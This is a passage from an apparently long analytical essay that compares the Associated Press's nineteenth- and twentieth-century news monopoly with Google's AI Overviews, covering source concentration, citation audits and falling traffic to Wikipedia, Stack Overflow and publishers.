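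Part of this is on record. William Henry Smith, a senior figure at the Western Associated Press, was a close friend of Hayes. Blevins's notes also cite the election as an example of political bias in news that the AP presented as neutral.

The stories about leaked telegrams are less certain. According to History News Network, Western Union gave The New York Times a telegram to keep Hayes from conceding. American Heritage gives a different account, in which John Reid, an editor at the Times, persuaded the Republican chairman, Zachariah Chandler, to wire party leaders in the disputed states, and men with bags of money soon headed south. Telegrams from Western Union's files did reach the press, but only a few years later. They embarrassed the Democrats, who had also tried to bribe the officials counting the votes.

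The AP's managers had a motive and an opportunity to help Hayes, but it is unknown how much, if at all, slanted reports affected the election. Most voters chose Tilden anyway, and the outcome depended on which votes the state boards threw out. Newspapers also had other sources. Shaw found that even in 1880, wire reports made up only 47% of the campaign stories he sampled from Wisconsin's dailies.

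### Reuters, Havas and Wolff

In 1870 the main European agencies, Reuters of London, Havas of Paris and Wolff of Berlin, agreed to divide their market by territory. Each would have the sole right to sell news in its own area and would exchange reports with the others. Reuters took the British Empire and East Asia. Havas took France, its colonies and southern Europe, and Wolff took Germany and much of northern and eastern Europe. The AP was their American partner.

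Nalbach, in *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance*, finds that the four agencies came to hold near-monopolies over telegraphic news in almost all newspapers, including those of independent South America. The agencies' low rates, speed and wide coverage were hard to match. Rantanen, in *Quickening Urgency*, argues that the American and European monopolies were connected. Innis describes one such connection, a contract the AP signed with the foreign agencies in 1893 during a struggle with a competitor, the United Press, which went bankrupt in 1897.

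Many people at the time suspected the agencies of planting or holding back reports for powerful friends. *"Poisoned at the Source"?* (2011) uses corporate and official records to show that the agencies relied on companies and governments for subsidies, information and the use of telegraph lines. This dependence gave the agencies good reason to please their backers, but it does not prove that any particular report was false.

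Telegraph cables also moved decisions toward capital cities. In *Communication as Culture* (1989), the communication scholar James Carey points out that before the Atlantic cable, it was hard to tell whether London officials or colonial governors set British policy. Once messages crossed the ocean in minutes, officials in London could give orders instead of reacting to what governors had already done. Innis associated this pattern with light media, and it is better supported here than in his ancient examples.

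### Innis on newspapers and radio

Innis told this history himself in "Technology and Public Opinion in the United States", a 1949 lecture revised for *The Bias of Communication*. He began with an older form of control. In the 1830s President Andrew Jackson's party had its own Washington newspaper, the Globe, and rewarded friendly editors with government printing and post office jobs. Small papers received the Globe through the free exchange and copied from it. Its editor, Francis Blair, also planted articles in country papers and then quoted them in the Globe.

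The telegraph undercut this system because regional dailies could get news from Washington without waiting for the party's paper. James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, was the last president to have such a paper in the capital. Western publishers then used their growing markets to break New York's control of the AP. Innis thought they ended up building a new monopoly, the national AP. He added that freedom of the press had helped hide this monopoly, presumably because people watching for government censors overlooked private control.

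He also complained about what newspapers did to people's sense of time. Publishers depended on advertising, advertisers wanted large circulations, and fresh news sold papers. The result was "an obsession with the immediate", which he elsewhere called present-mindedness, in which the latest event crowds out any sense of continuity. Innis connected this habit with the financial speculation of the 1920s but did not test the connection.

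Innis believed that the newspapers' monopoly had prompted competition from radio. Radio let politicians such as Franklin Roosevelt address voters directly, and Innis associated it with central government, planning and Roosevelt's election to a fourth term.

Innis's claims about radio and newspapers don't fit his own categories. Broadcasts cross great distances and leave no record unless somebody makes one, so radio should favour space, but he linked it with time and continuity. He also described newspapers as decentralizing, although he had tied light media such as paper to centralization. The effects in these cases seem to have depended on who owned the presses and stations and how far each one reached. We should therefore be careful about predicting an answer engine's effects from the fact that its text weighs nothing.

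### How news changed its language

Carey argued that the wire services changed how journalists wrote. An agency sold the same story to Republican and Democratic papers from Maine to California, so it needed wording that all of them could print and all their readers could understand. Writers cut regional expressions and anything that depended on a local joke. Tall stories, hoaxes, irony and satire became less common. Carey compared the new style to scientific language, in which each word is supposed to have one fixed meaning.

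The cost of telegrams had a similar effect. Newspapers had relied on correspondents who wrote letters to announce an event, describe it and explain what it meant. The telegraph replaced them with stringers, part-time reporters who sent only the bare facts. Someone at the other end of the line, who had often not seen the event, wrote the story from them. So many short reports arrived that editors needed routines for sorting them. Carey thought news came to resemble a commodity like grain, which dealers measure and ship.

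The telegraph was only one cause of neutral news. In *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, Hirano and Snyder cite historians who trace press independence to the "penny papers" of the 1830s. Innis quotes the publisher of one such paper, James Gordon Bennett, who renounced all political parties in 1835, nine years before Morse's line opened.

Shaw tested the connection on 1,097 stories about presidential campaigns that Wisconsin dailies published in October of election years from 1852 to 1916. He counted a story as biased if its value judgments left a modern reader with a good or bad impression of a candidate. From the 1880 election to the 1884 election, the share of stories that came from the wire rose from 47% to 89%, and the share that were biased fell from 42% to 3%. Over the whole period, he judged 3% of wire stories biased, compared with 41% of the others.

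The timing fits a change in supply. Western Union's network grew from about 234,000 to 431,000 miles of wire between 1880 and 1884, and the price of newsprint was falling, which left publishers with more money for news. Stories from other sources also became less biased, and Shaw suggested that local reporters may have imitated the wire's style, though he had no direct evidence.

He checked only whether each newspaper had added its own opinions to the wire text, so if the AP left out an awkward fact everywhere, every story could still pass as unbiased. Partisan papers contradicted each other, so a reader who bought two of them could see that something was in dispute, but a reader who bought two papers with the same AP report had no such warning.

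### Wider coverage, more of it shared

In a study of the 1840s, Wang measured how far each county was from the nearest daily paper with a telegraph connection to Washington, and tracked how news coverage and voter turnout changed as the network grew. In a sample of 102 small-town weeklies, cutting this distance by 100 miles increased coverage of national politics by about 5–10%. Cutting it by 260 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by about 3.2 percentage points.

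Wang found little evidence that faster news changed the parties' vote shares, and no link between faster news and the number of newspapers in a county. This is evidence against the simplest fear about a centralized medium, that it drives out local media and pushes everyone toward one party. But his data end in 1852, before Western Union and the AP formed a national alliance.

*Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) covers later decades, using 138 million front-page articles from scans of American local newspapers published from 1878 to 1977. Silcock and colleagues trained a model to recognize the same dispatch even after editors had shortened it. They found 2.7 million separate wire articles, printed about 32 million times in total, which is 23% of the front-page articles in the collection. The true share is probably higher, because they left out anything that appeared three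 times or fewer.

The dispatches came from more than 18,000 places, and about a quarter came from abroad. But 27% came from Washington alone, while New York and London supplied 5% each. A small-town reader in 1920 could learn about far more of the world than a reader in 1840, but much of that news was the same as what readers elsewhere were getting. Because variety within each paper can grow while the differences between papers shrink, researchers testing for narrowing have to specify which one they are measuring.

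Editors still had some influence over what readers saw. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) lists agency staff, about 100 regional AP bureaus and the local paper, any of which could change or shorten a story. Silcock and colleagues add that local papers wrote their own headlines. An answer engine may word its reply differently for each person, but no local editor reads the reply first and decides whether to run it.

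News outlets still depend on agencies. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) sampled 104,761 Danish news articles. Removing those that relied on the national agency, Ritzau, left only 51,005.

### Rivals from outside the AP

In the 1880s, papers outside the AP built up its first serious competitor, the United Press. In 1892 it emerged that AP members held a controlling interest in the United Press. The dispute that followed split the old AP, and the western group took over the name.

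More durable rivals came from publishers whom the AP had shut out, which fits Innis's idea of the margin. E. W. Scripps owned afternoon papers that sold to working people, and he believed the AP held back news for the morning papers. His organization helped create a new United Press in 1907. William Randolph Hearst, whom the AP had refused to admit in New York, founded the International News Service in 1909. During the First World War, the United Press sold news to South American papers that objected to Allied propaganda.

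These agencies gave editors a choice, but Innis noticed that they also led to newspaper chains, which hurt independent papers. Scripps and Hearst needed many papers of their own to pay for a worldwide service. The Supreme Court also helped the AP in 1918, when it ruled that Hearst's agency could not take published AP reports and sell them as its own. The AP's complaint was an early version of the one publishers now make against AI companies.

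According to ETHW's *Western Union*, the company fought off attempts to bring the telegraph under the Post Office but eventually lost its dominance to the telephone. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011) describes an earlier arrangement, an 1879 contract in which Western Union and the Bell telephone company divided the telegraph and telephone markets between them rather than compete.

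### The 1945 judgment

By the 1940s the AP had more than 1,200 member newspapers. Members had to give the AP the local news they gathered in their normal work, and they could not sell that news to anyone else. A newspaper could join without paying anything if it had no local competitor in the AP. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed the votes of a majority of the members voting and had to pay 10% of everything its local competitors had paid the AP since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, that came to $1,432,142.73.

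The United States government sued the Associated Press (AP) under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. The AP replied that other agencies existed and that some papers managed without its news. The government won in the U.S. Supreme Court on 18 June 1945, in *Associated Press v. United States*.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that an agreement to hamper competitors could be illegal even if the AP did not have a complete monopoly and its news was not indispensable. Rival agencies were not an easy alternative for new papers in 26 cities, where existing papers had contracts with all three main services. A newcomer there would have had to pay those papers large sums to get the United Press or Hearst's service.

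The AP also argued that the case violated freedom of the press. Black answered that this freedom depends on information from "diverse and antagonistic sources" and does not include a right to combine to stop others from publishing. The court thus refused to let press freedom protect a monopoly, which Innis complained it concealed.

The remedy was narrower than this reasoning. The AP could still choose its members, but a local competitor could no longer set conditions for a new applicant, and the AP could not consider how the applicant's admission would affect competition. The court suspended the AP's ban on selling news to outsiders until the AP changed its admission rules, but declined the government's request to end the ban permanently.

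The decree also left the AP's voting system in place. Members who owned AP bonds had extra votes in elections for directors, and in 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members held more than half the bonds.

Above all, the decree did not change what the AP wrote. A second AP paper gave a city another owner, editorial page and set of local reporters, but both papers might carry the same account of events in Washington. Black wrote that nobody was forcing the AP or its members to print anything against their judgment. The only such compulsion in the record came from the AP's own by-laws, which required members to publish some of its news or face a fine or expulsion.

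## Google's AI Overviews: which sources reach the reader

The AP supplied many newspapers with the same report, whereas Google's AI Overviews could give readers one answer drawn from more sources than they saw before. Google launched Overviews, which appear above its ordinary search results, in 2024. About a year later it added AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. By May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, and people could type a follow-up question under an Overview and continue in AI Mode.

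A small, fast version of Google's Gemini model writes each Overview from the pages retrieved for that search. In late 2025 a reader saw three of the sources with the answer and had to click to see the rest. Adding "-AI" to a search removes the Overview, but Google shows it by default.

### When Google writes an answer

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025. For each query, they recorded the links on the first page of ordinary Google results, the links in any Overview, and the links that the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave when it could search the web. The set included 5,000 queries typical of what people type, and Google produced an Overview for 51.5% of those.

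How often Overviews appeared depended heavily on the type of query. They appeared for 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit, but for only 17.4% of short product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy". When Grossman and colleagues used questions about the same kinds of product instead, the figure rose to 92%. Many searches without an Overview therefore come from people who want to buy something or reach a particular site. Well over half of people who want an explanation probably get an Overview.

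Google rarely showed Overviews for breaking news. They appeared for 8.1% of trending searches, and for 4.8% when the topic had started trending in the previous five days. But they appeared for 93.8% of questions about what a member of Congress or a losing candidate was known for.

### The number and size of the sources

Overviews cited at least as many pages as ordinary search showed. Grossman and colleagues studied the 7,439 queries for which search, Overviews and Gemini all gave sources. They took each site's popularity from Tranco, a ranking of websites made for researchers.

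| | Ordinary search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sources per query | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.68 |
| Queries whose top-ranked source was one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Share of all sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

Overviews differed from ordinary search mainly in which site came first. Across all links, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points. Being listed first in an Overview also matters less than it seems, because the reader already has an answer and may not visit the site.

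AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results had few pages in common. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages two lists share by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of nine pages with three in common score 3/15, or 0.20. Overviews and ordinary results scored 0.18 on average, and Overviews and Gemini scored only 0.11, even though Google makes both.

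Low overlap between search engines is not new. In a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than they did with Overviews in the main collection. But relatively few people used Bing, while Google shows Overviews to its whole audience.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with 4,706 queries in September 2025. On average, 53% of the sites in an Overview were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were not even in the top 100. Few readers would have scrolled far enough to find them. The number of sources also varied by product, and GPT-4o cited fewer than one page per answer on average when searching was optional.

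Citing more obscure sites did not help the AI systems cover more subjects. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts relevant to each query, then checked how many of them each engine mentioned. Ordinary search results covered 78% of the concepts, counting only the titles and short extracts on the results page, while the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. On the queries where the engines agreed least, median coverage was 67% for ordinary search and 55% for Overviews. Many of these queries were ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?", which could be about mathematics or incomes. A short answer may cover only one of these meanings, while a list of links can include both.

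### Which sites gain and lose

Most of the large sites whose position changed appeared less often in Overviews than in ordinary results, but Google's own sites, google.com and YouTube, appeared more often. Grossman and colleagues did not establish why. Google may favour its own sites, or videos may suit the how-to questions that tend to produce Overviews. YouTube's videos come from a huge number of creators, so these links do not all express Google's view, but they keep the reader on a site that Google owns.

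Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions. In answers about politicians, they cited congress.gov less often, but The New York Times, Politico and the AP's site more often. About 11.4% of the sources in these Overviews had a medium or low credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. The difference is small, and only about half the sources had a rating.

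Publishers can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and out of the sources it cites. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, so Google appears to have respected their choice.

Google states that blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's search ranking or its availability to Overviews, yet Overviews cited sites that block it significantly less often than ordinary search listed them. The difference remained after Grossman and colleagues accounted for the sites' popularity and subject matter. This does not prove that Google penalizes these sites, because sites that block AI crawlers may also have paywalls, for example, which could make their pages harder to summarize.

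At that time, a publisher could leave Overviews only by leaving Google's search results altogether. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of Overviews without losing their ranking, and Google planned to offer the same controls worldwide (Stan, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, 2026). Google had nine months to comply and was testing the controls with a limited number of British sites (CBINEWS, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*, 2026).

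Opting out may still hurt a publisher, because Google can write the Overview from other sites and place it above the publisher's link. But the publishers with the most original reporting have a reason to withdraw, and if they do, readers may get answers based on weaker sources.

### Why measures of concentration disagree

Companies that advise brands on AI search publish rankings of the sites that answer engines cite most. These rankings can make the sources look extremely concentrated, while the audits of Google find that many sources are obscure. Both can be accurate because they measure different things.

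For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of the remaining sites received only one citation.

Wikipedia came first, with 15.2% of the citations that went to those 25 sites, or about 3.6% of all citations. A company that tracked only the leading sites could truthfully publish the higher number, and readers could easily mistake it for Wikipedia's share of all citations.

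Allaham and Diakopoulos summarized the distribution with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every site receives the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 if a single site receives nearly all of them. For n sites, where x is the number of citations each site receives:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every pair i, j) ÷ (2 × n² × average of x)

The sum in the Gini index counts each pair of sites in both directions, so four sites with 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations have an index of 0.45. Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated an index of 0.68 for the four engines together. Individual scores ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT.

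A score of 0.68 means that citations were spread unevenly across sites, but readers may still have seen many sources. The index leaves out sites with no citations, so it can rise when an engine starts citing many small sites once each. Allaham and Diakopoulos also had no score for ordinary search, so their result cannot show whether answer engines increased concentration.

Suppose people ask 100 different questions. A search engine shows five links for each, drawn from 50 popular sites that each appear ten times. An answer engine cites ten pages for each question. Ten popular sites appear in 40 answers each, and 600 small sites appear once each.

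| | Search engine | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Links per question | 5 | 10 |
| Different sites | 50 | 610 |
| Links to small sites | 0% | 60% |
| Share of links held by the top ten sites | 20% | 40% |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.38 |
| Effective number of sites | 50 | 60 |

The answer engine looks more concentrated if we use the top ten sites' share or the Gini index. But it gives each reader twice as many links, most of them to small sites. The effective number of sites, meaning the number of equally popular sites that would produce the same concentration, also rises. We calculate it by squaring each site's share of the links, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total.

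Two measures of citation could also be confused. Each popular site in the example appears in 40% of the answer engine's replies but receives only 4% of its citations. Sielinski (2026), who works for the vendor IQRush, calls the first figure citation prevalence and the second citation share in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. He also warns against relying on one round of questions. In a sample of 200 queries about running gear, OpenAI's search product gave 9.5% of its citations to Tom's Guide and 6.0% to Runner's World. The 95% ranges overlap, at roughly 5.5–12.5% and 4–8%, so another round could easily have reversed their order.

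These measures don't show whether the sites are independent of each other. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16% of them. The share was 7.3% for pages cited by ChatGPT and 27.8% for those cited by Copilot. The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of the articles in a test sample from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. Nearly all the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Some of the apparent variety among small sites may therefore come from a few language models, whose text an answer engine then summarizes.

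### How rival engines choose

Other AI engines also cite mostly different sites from those in Google's ordinary results. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, and compared the sites each engine cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.2% for Perplexity. For more than half the requests, GPT-4o and Google had no sites in common.

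An engine that cites unfamiliar sites can still rely heavily on one kind of source. In a separate set of 300 queries about consumer electronics, 34% of Google's results came from social media and forums, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 65% of Claude's sources and 41% of Google's results. A buyer who used Claude would have seen more professional reviews but hardly any comments from ordinary owners.

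The AI engines also cited newer pages. The median electronics page they cited was between 62 and 90 days old, compared with 130 days for Google, and the gap was wider for cars. Chen and colleagues could find dates for only 62% of Google's electronics pages and 44% of its car pages, so the exact gap is uncertain. Innis might have seen this as another case of present-mindedness, though a recent review is usually more useful to someone choosing a phone.

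What the model learned in training can also reduce the influence of the pages it retrieves. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from web pages, swapped the names of two products or firms throughout, and asked it to rank them all again. Well-known names moved by 2.6 places on average and lesser-known ones by 4.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on its training when it ranks famous brands. Their evidence is limited, because just shuffling the extracts moved well-known names by 2.3 places and lesser-known ones by 4.2. The rankings of lesser-known names may simply have been less stable.

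Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found even less agreement between companies. On 6 June 2026, ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity answered 15 questions about software for tracking a brand's visibility in AI search. In 84.9% of the comparisons between two engines, the two cited no pages in common. Tannenbaum writes for Aiso Boost, a vendor in this market, and 15 commercial questions are too few to represent search in general. Still, the result is consistent with the larger audits, which also found that different engines choose different pages.

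People who ask several answer engines may see a different set of sources from each, unlike people who read the same wire report in two newspapers. The different sources could still lead to similar answers.

### Many sources, one answer

A list of search results often shows readers that sources disagree. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions that could be answered with yes, no or something in between, and labelled each of Google's top ten results separately. All ten took the same position for only 16% of the questions. Some of the variety may have come from extracts that barely addressed the question, but readers could still see that the results differed. An AI answer can also report disagreement, and 26% of them were mixed, but the software that writes the answer determines how much disagreement to include.

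Grossman and colleagues examined Google's AI Overviews using 1,000 debate questions, including whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming. The Overviews opened with a yes or a no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's answers. Some then gave both sides, and a plain yes may be reasonable for some questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Even so, many of the questions depend on values as well as facts, and a reader who stops after a yes or a no gets only a position that Google's software generated.

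When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no questions after five minutes and again after a day, the Overviews' overall answer changed in 11–17% of cases. For example, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre was correctly no at first, but yes five minutes later. When they repeated their main queries about two months later, the Overviews' links overlapped with the earlier ones by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary results.

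Small changes in wording affected the sources too. Grossman and colleagues added a question mark, or replaced "United States" with "U.S.", and scored the similarity of the source lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top links. For Overviews, similarity fell from 0.69 for two identical searches to 0.49 for the edited ones. For ordinary results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Different readers therefore see different sites, which works against uniformity, but two people may also get conflicting answers to the same question without knowing it.

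An AI Overview can cite several pages even when only one supports its answer. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and the Overview named Paul. Of the pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that Paul had won. Google had collected a variety of sources, but its software repeated the false claim from one of them.

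In May 2026 the radio programme On Point asked Google's AI Mode whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. According to the programme's transcript, *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, AI Mode listed arguments for both sides. The only link attached to the arguments that the rulings were harmful led to Instagram, though a list at the side of the page included The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter and guest on the programme, said Google now has to make political judgments about wording that it could avoid when it sent readers to other people's pages.

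Ordinary search already let Google decide which pages came first. With an Overview, Google also controls the explanation, whether the software uses three sites or thirty. For Innis's theory, the number of sources therefore matters to whether knowledge is narrowing, but whether a few control it depends on who selects and summarizes those sources.

### Google's control over the links

Google also decides how easily readers can see the sources. On 15 October 2026 it announced that Overviews and AI Mode would include more links within the text and place them higher up. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google was also testing a section for official websites at the top of AI Mode's answers. It was also expanding the rows that link to coverage of developing stories and prioritize publishers the user has selected.

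Less than a month later, Google was testing a layout that moved the source icons from the top of an Overview to the bottom. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*, thought this could make the sources harder to find. The following week, Google seemed to have made sources easier to see. The source cards to the right of an Overview had been faded until the reader clicked, but now they were fully visible, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*.

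Most of the audits predate these changes, so their figures describe an earlier version of the product. By redesigning it, one company can quickly change which sites readers notice, even if the software retrieves the same pages. The British order limits this power a little by requiring clear attribution and links, though a publisher cited in an Overview still cannot edit the summary.

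## Wikipedia and news publishers as suppliers of AI answers

Innis wrote about Canada's exports before he wrote about media. In *The Fur Trade in Canada* (1930), he described how trappers and traders sent beaver pelts to Europe, where hat-makers turned them into felt. The most profitable work stayed in the centre, first France and later Britain, and buyers there largely set the prices. The hinterland, the distant region that supplied the pelts, specialized in furs and suffered when European demand fell. Economists call this kind of raw material a staple.

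Answer engines have a similar relationship with websites. Google and OpenAI collect other people's articles, turn them into answers, and earn money from advertising or subscriptions. But a Wikipedia article stays online no matter how many models train on it, whereas fur traders had to move west as trappers killed off the beaver.

Copying costs the supplier money. Bots make up 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. People mostly request popular pages, which nearby servers have already stored, but crawlers also request obscure ones, which the main data centre has to supply at greater expense.

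The greater risk is to new writing. Visitors bring publishers advertising income and subscribers, and some of Wikipedia's visitors become donors or editors. If answer engines keep those visitors away, the sites may produce less. People could not then easily return to them, which would meet the test of dependence.

### Fewer clicks from Google

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) uses browsing data that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

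The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the wording of the searches and each person's habits, but they don't claim that Overviews caused it. Overviews often appear for questions that need only a short answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. Pew also collected the results pages in April, so some Overviews may not have been there when people searched.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by hiding Overviews from some users at random. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. A second group used Google as normal. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people for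 whom it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an Overview, so the Overview very probably caused the difference.

Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly ten clicks for every hundred searches overall. People did not search more to compensate, and their clicks on advertisements did not change. The participants were active desktop Chrome users, and the effect may differ on phones. However, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomized experiment also found a fall of about 40%.

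Chatbots send even fewer readers to other sites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that people followed an external link in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia gets most of its visitors from search engines. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how many of these visitors it lost to Google's AI Overviews in 2024. Google introduced Overviews to all American users that May, but they did not become a standard part of search in Germany or France before the study period ended in December. The paper therefore compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French.

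The average English article had 4,222 search visits a month before May and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3% as many. For German articles, the figure was 89.2%. The ratio of the two percentages is 0.945, so English articles had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at around 100 million visits a month.

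Roughly two-thirds of the fall in English therefore also happened in German, where Overviews were not a standard part of search. The season may explain some of this shared fall, and so may chatbots, which Germans could also use. This method thus measures only the effect of Overviews, not of AI as a whole. It probably understates that effect, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If all the lost visits were American, Wikipedia lost 12–14% of its American search visits. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of search visits.

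The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, found that human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. It calculated this after improving its bot detection, because a surge of visits from Brazil had turned out to be bots disguised as people. Marshall Miller, a Foundation executive quoted by FlowingData (2025), blamed both generative AI and social media, but a simple comparison of two years cannot separate their effects. More recent counts are doubtful because users on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025* report an unexplained jump that affected Wikipedias in languages with Latin scripts.

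Wikipedia was also losing ground before ChatGPT. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calculates in *Wikipedia at 25* that annual page views on Wikimedia's sites fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose by 83%. Henner thinks younger people prefer short items in social media feeds to encyclopedia articles, and that AI sped up the decline but did not cause it. The Foundation describes the decline as a lasting change. Its goal for 2026, according to Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), was to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

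### Editors and people who ask questions

So far, Wikipedia's readership has fallen faster than its editing activity. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia, up to July 2025. They found short-term changes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but little evidence that it altered the longer trends. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a review of earlier research, also describes the effects on editing as muted.

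Longer trends among Wikipedia's editors were already unfavourable. Reeves and colleagues found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work of governing the site. Henner reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, even though the number of edits rose by 37%. Many editors start as readers who notice a mistake and correct it, so a loss of readers may take years to affect the number of experienced editors. The data also end before Overviews reached their present scale.

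Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined much sooner. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that its activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the largest drops were in posts about the most widely used programming languages.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty, to see which kinds had disappeared. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. After the release, the share of basic and intermediate questions fell significantly faster in topics that Stack Overflow had already covered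 heavily, where models had plenty of old answers to learn from.

These are shares, so they do not show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total fell from 100 questions to 25, an increase in the advanced share from 15% to 54% would mean a drop from 15 advanced questions to about 13.

Losing another question about loops does little harm because earlier answers are still online, but new software has no earlier answers. In one encouraging example from Han and colleagues, the share of questions tagged for OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. Still, when a programmer solves a problem in a private chat, other programmers and rival models can't learn from the solution.

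Reddit communities have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people ask factual questions with communities that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. The results rule out a decline of more than 3.4%, although an earlier study reported an 8.3% decline in Reddit's advice communities. People may go to Reddit for other users' experiences and company as much as for facts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite research in which Reddit communities received more comments after gaining exposure in Overviews.

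### Whether the lost visits mattered

Google argues that Overviews send websites better visitors, because people who only want a quick fact no longer need to click. A reader who looks up the height of a mountain may gain nothing from loading a whole page.

If this were the main effect, the clicks that remained should have been more valuable on average. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw Overviews and people who did not in how long they stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. The people who saw Overviews also did not find information easier to get or rate their results more highly. A quick visit can also matter more to the site than to the reader, because it gives Wikipedia a chance to ask for a donation and the reader a chance to notice the edit button.

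The argument that AI answers lead people to obscure material has more support. PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search*, which covers an earlier version of the study by Shi and colleagues, reports that different households followed ChatGPT's links to different niche sites. Each household's visits were no more widely spread than with Google. A small site may therefore gain readers it would never have had, though from a much smaller flow of visits.

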